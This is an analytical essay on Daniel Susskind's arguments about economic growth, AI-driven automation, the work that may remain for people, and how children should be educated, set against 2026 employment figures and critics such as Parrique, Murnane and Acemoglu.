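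Governments began to pursue growth even later. Economists had no reliable measure of national output until the 1940s, when officials needed to know how much a country could spend on war. During the Cold War, growth became a way to tell which side was winning.

Susskind thinks growth comes mainly from ideas. The economist Robert Solow found that additional capital and labour explained only about an eighth of the doubling in American output per person between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed the rest to technological progress. Economists call ideas "non-rival" because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Any number of farmers can use the same method of rotating crops at once, which isn't true of a tractor.

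In *We Must Change the Nature of Growth*, Susskind (2024) recommends producing more ideas by weakening protection for existing intellectual property, spending more on research, giving better chances to people who are now unlikely to become inventors, and using AI more in research. He also blames growth for climate change, inequality, damaged communities and technologies that threaten work. His programme could speed up the automation he warned about in 2020, because he wants copyright law to protect the material that AI companies train on less strongly.

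His solution is to change the direction of technological progress through taxes, subsidies, regulation and social norms. Climate policy is his main example. In 2008 Nicholas Stern estimated that cutting carbon emissions by 80% would cost 2% of output, and by 2020 Britain's Climate Change Committee put the cost of eliminating them at 0.5%. Redirecting technology that affects work would be harder. A government can measure carbon, but officials would struggle to know what to tax when the same program may help one worker and replace another.

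### The argument with degrowth

Supporters of degrowth want a planned reduction in production and consumption to protect the environment. Susskind agrees that the present path cannot continue, but rejects their claim that infinite growth is impossible on a finite planet, because he thinks people can keep finding better ways to use the same resources. He also argues that freezing output per person worldwide would mean either leaving 800 million people in extreme poverty or cutting the incomes of the other 7.1 billion.

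That calculation addresses a policy most of Susskind's opponents don't support. Kunkel (2024), in *The Intractable Puzzle of Growth*, objects that they generally want to limit resource use, not GDP itself. The degrowth economist Timothée Parrique (2025), in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, wants mainly the economies of rich countries to shrink. Parrique does accept that those economies would get smaller, so Susskind is entitled to call this a recession.

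Parrique's objection about time is harder to answer. Even if ideas could support growth for thousands of years, the environmental damage is happening now. He says no country has reduced its total ecological footprint while its economy grew, and he criticises Susskind for relying on carbon emissions and the falling price of solar power. Cheap solar panels do not stop deforestation, and electricity provides only about a fifth of the energy the world's consumers use.

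Susskind could reply that degrowth has a timing problem too. Parrique admits he can think of few places where a politician could win an election by promising degrowth, and a policy that voters reject won't cut emissions by 2030 either. Susskind's approach is easier to adopt, but he has not shown it would work fast enough or for problems other than carbon.

Where growth conflicts with other goals, Susskind wants citizens to choose between them. He would limit GDP to measuring market production and set it beside a few separate indicators, such as measures of inequality and the environment. Better technology can ease some conflicts, but others will remain, such as the one between cheap imports and the towns that lose their industries to them. He regards these as moral questions that economists cannot settle. According to Wolters Kluwer's *What's it all about?*, he would put them to "mini-publics"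 such as citizens' assemblies, small groups of ordinary people who meet to discuss an issue.

### The 2020 forecast and the jobs figures of 2026

Nearly seven years after *A World Without Work* was published, neither Britain nor the United States has mass unemployment. The American rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026), compared with the 3.7% Chace gave in his review of the book. The British rate was 4.6% between July and September (EconoTimes, *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September*, 2026), though the Office for National Statistics warned that changes to its survey made short-term movements less certain.

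Hiring looks weaker. ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) reports that British payrolls fell by 34,000 and that vacancies were at their lowest since 2014, excluding the pandemic. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimating that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

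If AI is responsible, this looks more like the beginning of frictional than structural unemployment, because the economy is still creating other kinds of jobs. But the estimate of 1.5 million is based on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and higher interest rates or a correction after the post-pandemic hiring boom could also have reduced office jobs. It is also unclear from the figures whether the people who missed out on office work found other jobs, or what those jobs paid.

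Susskind expected plenty of work to remain for a couple of decades, so low unemployment doesn't refute him, though it does count against anyone who thought AI would have caused mass unemployment by now. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. When the book appeared, about one in six American men of working age had left the workforce, twice the share in 1940. In Susskind's 2017 model, everyone keeps a job while pay falls, so a government could report full employment as workers grew poorer.

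Economists could better test his forecast of structural unemployment by tracking employment among all working-age adults, the pay of people who change jobs, and workers' share of national income over many years. The forecast would look wrong if machines came to do most of today's tasks and most adults still had well-paid work. He set no date for it, so a few years of good employment figures cannot disprove it.

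## What work will remain and what children should learn

In *What Will Remain for People to Do?* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Susskind supposed that machines could do everything and asked what paid work people would still have. His 2020 forecast had not depended on that assumption. He argued that some work would remain, because people might still be cheaper for some tasks, customers might want a person for others, and there might be decisions that only a person ought to make. He also thinks that each of these reasons could stop applying.

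The essay is about a world with AGI, which Susskind defines more strictly than most people do. He means AI that can do every economically useful task more productively than a person, including both plumbing and legal research. He doesn't say when it will arrive. He notes that the heads of the largest AI companies expect something like it within a decade, but says there are good reasons to discount what they say.

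### Tasks it would pay to leave to people

A machine that spends an hour on one task cannot spend that hour on another. Susskind asks readers to imagine that the footballer Lionel Messi is secretly the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because each hour of knitting would cost him an hour's pay as a footballer, while slower knitters give up far less. In economists' terms, Messi has an absolute advantage in both activities but a comparative advantage only in football. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why the United States can gain by buying rice from Vietnam even if American farmers are more productive.

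To apply this to machines, suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or clean 10 hotel rooms, while a person can draft one contract or clean two rooms. Each room the machine cleans means 10 fewer contracts, while each room the person cleans means half a contract fewer. The economy therefore produces more if the person cleans and the machine drafts, although the machine is better at both.

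The person might still earn very little. If the machine rents for £5 an hour and can clean a room for 50p, no hotel will pay a person more than that per room, so someone who cleans two rooms an hour earns at most £1 an hour. If machines were so scarce that one rented for £100 an hour, the same person could earn up to £20 an hour. Susskind makes a similar point about laundry-folding robots, which businesses often don't use because a human cleaner costs less.

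Susskind calls the protection that comparative advantage gives workers a "general equilibrium limit", because it appears only once wages and machine rents have adjusted to each other across the economy. He is confident that it would leave people some tasks, but not that the pay would be enough to live on. He considers the research inconclusive, since his own 2017 model and Acemoglu and Restrepo's give different results.

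### Customers who want a person

Susskind had already accepted that people sometimes value how a task is done, as with coffee and bedside care. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it, and some shoppers pay extra for a hand-tailored suit. He calls such protections for human work "preference limits".

His best example is chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team. For a time these teams could beat a machine playing alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained against itself for a day, then beat the best existing chess program over a hundred games without losing one. Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything. Yet by 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship, because people enjoy watching other people test their limits.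 People clearly still prefer to watch human players, even though machines are better, but few players make a living from chess.

Empathy could protect many more jobs, but Susskind thinks professionals exaggerate how much. He cites automated checkouts, along with his earlier example of clients who only wanted their taxes done. He distinguishes two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, and some machines already do this better than people, for instance when telling real pain from faked pain. Affective empathy is feeling it too. He sees no progress there and expects none unless someone builds a conscious machine, so a dying patient who wants another being to share their suffering would still need a person.

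But tastes can change. Susskind doubts that patients will still insist on a human doctor's diagnosis if machines become much better at it. Audiences might even come to prefer art by a machine that can draw on far more human experience than any one composer.

He told a story about the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in his Gresham lecture *The Future of Creativity* (September 2026). Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program would have to live through joy and grief before it could compose like a great musician, but at a concert in 1997 he watched an audience mistake a computer's piece for Bach. A preference for human work can protect a composer only if listeners know who wrote the music. This is less of a concern for nurses and live performers than for illustrators or composers of advertising music.

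### Decisions that people ought to make

Many people believe that humans should make certain decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon, even if a machine would decide better. Susskind calls these "moral limits". Some philosophers who defend them argue that only people are capable of moral judgement, and others that only a person can be held responsible. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, sees a kind of solidarity when one rational being judges another.

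With AGI, Susskind adds the broader moral task of making sure that such a system acts in line with human values, which researchers call the alignment problem. Most assume that people should do this work, though he notes that OpenAI planned as early as 2022 to train AI systems to help with it.

Susskind thinks moral limits hold only if they do not depend on results. Some defenders want a human judge because a person can explain a decision, but he replies that a doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis soon falls back on instinct, and a machine may one day give the clearer explanation. Anyone who gives results any weight must accept that a good enough machine should decide instead. Someone who cares only about who decides can keep objecting indefinitely, so this is potentially the firmest of his limits, but he expects such purists to waver as the machines' results improve.

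Moral limits may also protect few jobs. If the law required a human signature on every prison sentence, a court might need only one judge to review the sentences that ten judges decide now. The essay shows that some work could survive, but not that there would be enough of it, because Susskind does not estimate how many people any of the limits would keep employed.

### Education as a response for now

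Susskind discussed both these long-run questions and more immediate ones in his Gresham lectures. He began in September 2025 with a lecture on automation anxiety. In April 2026, in a lecture also called *A World Without Work*, he discussed structural technological unemployment, which he called possible but not inevitable. If it came, he expected demand for people's work to decline gradually rather than collapse.

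In the next lecture, *Education – And Its Limits* (May 2026), he turned to what governments should do in the meantime. He still expects the main problem for now to be frictional unemployment rather than a shortage of jobs. He argues that more education is the best response, but that governments need to change what "more" means. It meant sending more children to school early in the twentieth century, and more young people to university by the end of it.

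Susskind wants much more education to take place later in life. An American state school pupil receives about $18,000 of public spending a year and an undergraduate about $13,000. After that, he says, the average adult gets about $10 a year. He considers Singapore's programme for adults the most ambitious. It gives people over 40 a one-off credit worth about $3,000. If nobody can predict which skills employers will want, it makes little sense to spend almost the whole education budget before people start work.

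He also wants to change how people learn. In the early 1980s the psychologist Benjamin Bloom found that an average student with a personal tutor did better than 98% of students in an ordinary class. Few schools can afford a tutor for every child, but Susskind thinks AI can now do the job cheaply. He finds that the latest systems explain things better than many teachers he has watched, and better than he does himself. This is his impression, not a trial result, and Bloom studied human tutors, who can also notice when a pupil has stopped trying.

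He also proposes training people in simulations, as astronauts and nuclear plant managers already do. He suggests that junior lawyers, who may now spend five to ten years mostly on routine documents, could practise by arguing a case against an AI opponent in front of an AI judge. If someone pays for the training, this might ease the shortage of experienced staff that Mike Clancy feared would result from employers cutting junior jobs.

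For the reasons he gave in his 2020 book, Susskind does not think education is a cure-all. He again proposes that book's remedies, above all having the state share out income.

### Coding and the search for future-proof skills

He wrote *What Should My Children Do?* for parents, teachers and young people. It came out in Britain in September 2026 and in the United States in November. Its central claim is that nobody can identify a "future-proof" skill, one that will stay valuable because AI cannot learn it. Simon Usborne of the Guardian, quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, approved of Susskind's refusal to name the jobs that will survive.

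In the May lecture, Susskind illustrated this point with the story of coding in schools. He had worked in the Strategy Unit under Gordon Brown and then in the Policy Unit under David Cameron's coalition. A year or two after he left government, Cameron's government decided that children in England's state schools should learn to code from the age of five. Coding replaced lessons in word processing and spreadsheets in 2014, and the education secretary, Michael Gove, promised that it would equip every child for the twenty-first century.

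Other countries followed. Finland, according to Susskind, dropped long division from its curriculum in 2016 to make room for coding, and in 2019 Joe Biden told an American crowd that coal miners could learn to program. Chatbots that were especially good at writing code then appeared. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had written 90% of its own code. Susskind concludes that the policy barely prepared children for the next five years.

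AI has advanced just as fast in mathematics. On 1 April 2025 Timothy Gowers joked that a chatbot had solved a research problem for him, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Susskind admits that the contrast makes his argument look a little stronger than it is, since Gowers was an early user of AI in mathematics.

The coding story shows that ministers were overconfident, but not that the lessons were wasted. Children who were five in 2014 are now about 17, and most have yet to look for a full-time job. The complementing force may also apply, since software that writes code could raise demand for people who can decide what to build and check the result. Richard Murnane, an economist who proposed the ALM hypothesis with two colleagues, reports some evidence of this in his review of the book, *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI* (2026). He calls the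 record so far mixed, with AI reducing demand for workers in customer service, data entry and bookkeeping, but raising it in engineering and data science, construction, and heating and cooling.

Murnane nonetheless agrees with the practical advice that parents should not steer children towards careers they hope will be safe. He thinks children who follow their interests are likely to become happier adults.

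### Teaching and testing with and without AI

Susskind thinks children should learn the basics (literacy, numeracy and critical thinking) and how to use AI well. He calls the basics a "no-regret" choice because whatever skills turn out to matter will depend on them. That makes them different from a craft such as making tallow candles by hand, which nobody misses and no other trade depended on.

Susskind worries that AI will make the basics easier to neglect. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, regularly tests 15-year-olds around the world, and scores in some basic skills have fallen since about 2009. AI chatbots cannot have started that decline, but he fears they will deepen it. He offers no data yet showing that they have.

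He would also spend a third of all teaching time, from primary school to professional training, on using AI effectively. That is a lot to take from a timetable in which the basics already need more attention. It also relies on a forecast. Susskind is surely right that children will grow up surrounded by AI, but the tricks for getting good answers from today's chatbots could become outdated as quickly as the coding lessons did. The more durable part of his proposal is teaching pupils to judge the answers. He points to a database of almost 1,500 legal cases involving material that AI had invented.

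His formula for combining the two aims is "teach both, test both", a phrase from The Conduit's *How to Flourish in the Age of AI*, a notice for one of his talks. Susskind wants pupils to practise and sit exams both with AI and without it. The model is the pocket calculator, which disrupted mathematics lessons without ending them. In England, for example, 16-year-olds sit one GCSE mathematics paper without a calculator and two with one.

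The Irish Times' *What Should My Children Do? by Daniel Susskind* (2026) finds helpful suggestions in the book but says Susskind "leans heavily" on the analogy between chatbots and calculators. He does not seem to have replied. He had, however, pointed out a limit to the analogy in the May lecture, five months before the review, when he said that people cannot trust a chatbot's answer the way they can trust a calculator's.

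This difference strengthens the case for teaching the basics, because a pupil who knows nothing about a subject cannot catch the machine's mistakes. A bigger problem is that a chatbot can do the whole assignment, including the critical thinking that Susskind counts as a basic skill, whereas a calculator does only the arithmetic and leaves the pupil to work out which sum to do. An exam without AI would reveal only afterwards that a pupil had skipped the practice.

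### Higher pay for care, teaching and the arts

Susskind refuses to name future-proof skills, but he says which jobs might gain if AGI arrived. In a passage that Murnane quotes and calls provocative, Susskind lists care work, teaching, nursing and the arts, which employers tend to pay badly for now. He argues that pay could improve because these jobs offer "the involvement of a human being", which AI can never supply.

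This is a more hopeful form of the preference limit from the Knight essay, and it has the same weakness. Even if customers want a human carer, they may not pay that carer well. If AGI took over law, accountancy and programming, many of the people who lost those jobs would look for work in care and teaching, and the competition would hold wages down. Pay would rise only if demand grew faster than the number of applicants. That could happen in a rich economy where machines made most other things cheap and people spent the savings on services provided by other people. But customers would need an income to do this, and if most income went to the owners of machines, the state might have to pay for much of the care and teaching.

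### The dispute over soft skills

Daron Acemoglu argues that advances in AI will make "soft skills", such as communication and teamwork, more important. Susskind says in the book that this view is mistaken. His reasons are probably those he gave in the Knight essay: machines can read emotions and, more importantly, can often solve a customer's problem without empathy.

Murnane finds this one of the less convincing parts of the book. He grants that AI companions now imitate empathy impressively, but says Ben Weidmann and David Deming have shown that soft skills have continued to serve people well as AI has developed.

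Weidmann and Deming released the study he cites as a working paper in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They measured people's individual abilities, assigned them at random to several teams in turn, and used the members' scores to predict how well each team would do. Some people repeatedly lifted their teams above the prediction. These "team players" did better on a test of social intelligence but had no higher IQs than anyone else, and social skills improved a team's results about as much as IQ did. The random assignment makes this good evidence that social skills help people work together, but the study cannot show whether employers will need as many human teams once AI can do part of the work.

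Susskind's examples show machines doing some jobs that used to involve empathy, but not that employers have begun to pay less for it in the jobs that remain. He and Acemoglu may be closer than the argument suggests, because Susskind expects AGI to raise the value of nursing, teaching and care, which all call for soft skills. He would attribute that to customers wanting a person, however well a machine could imitate one. Pay and hiring since 2022 in jobs that rely on social skills would be a better test of Acemoglu's claim than an experiment from 2020.
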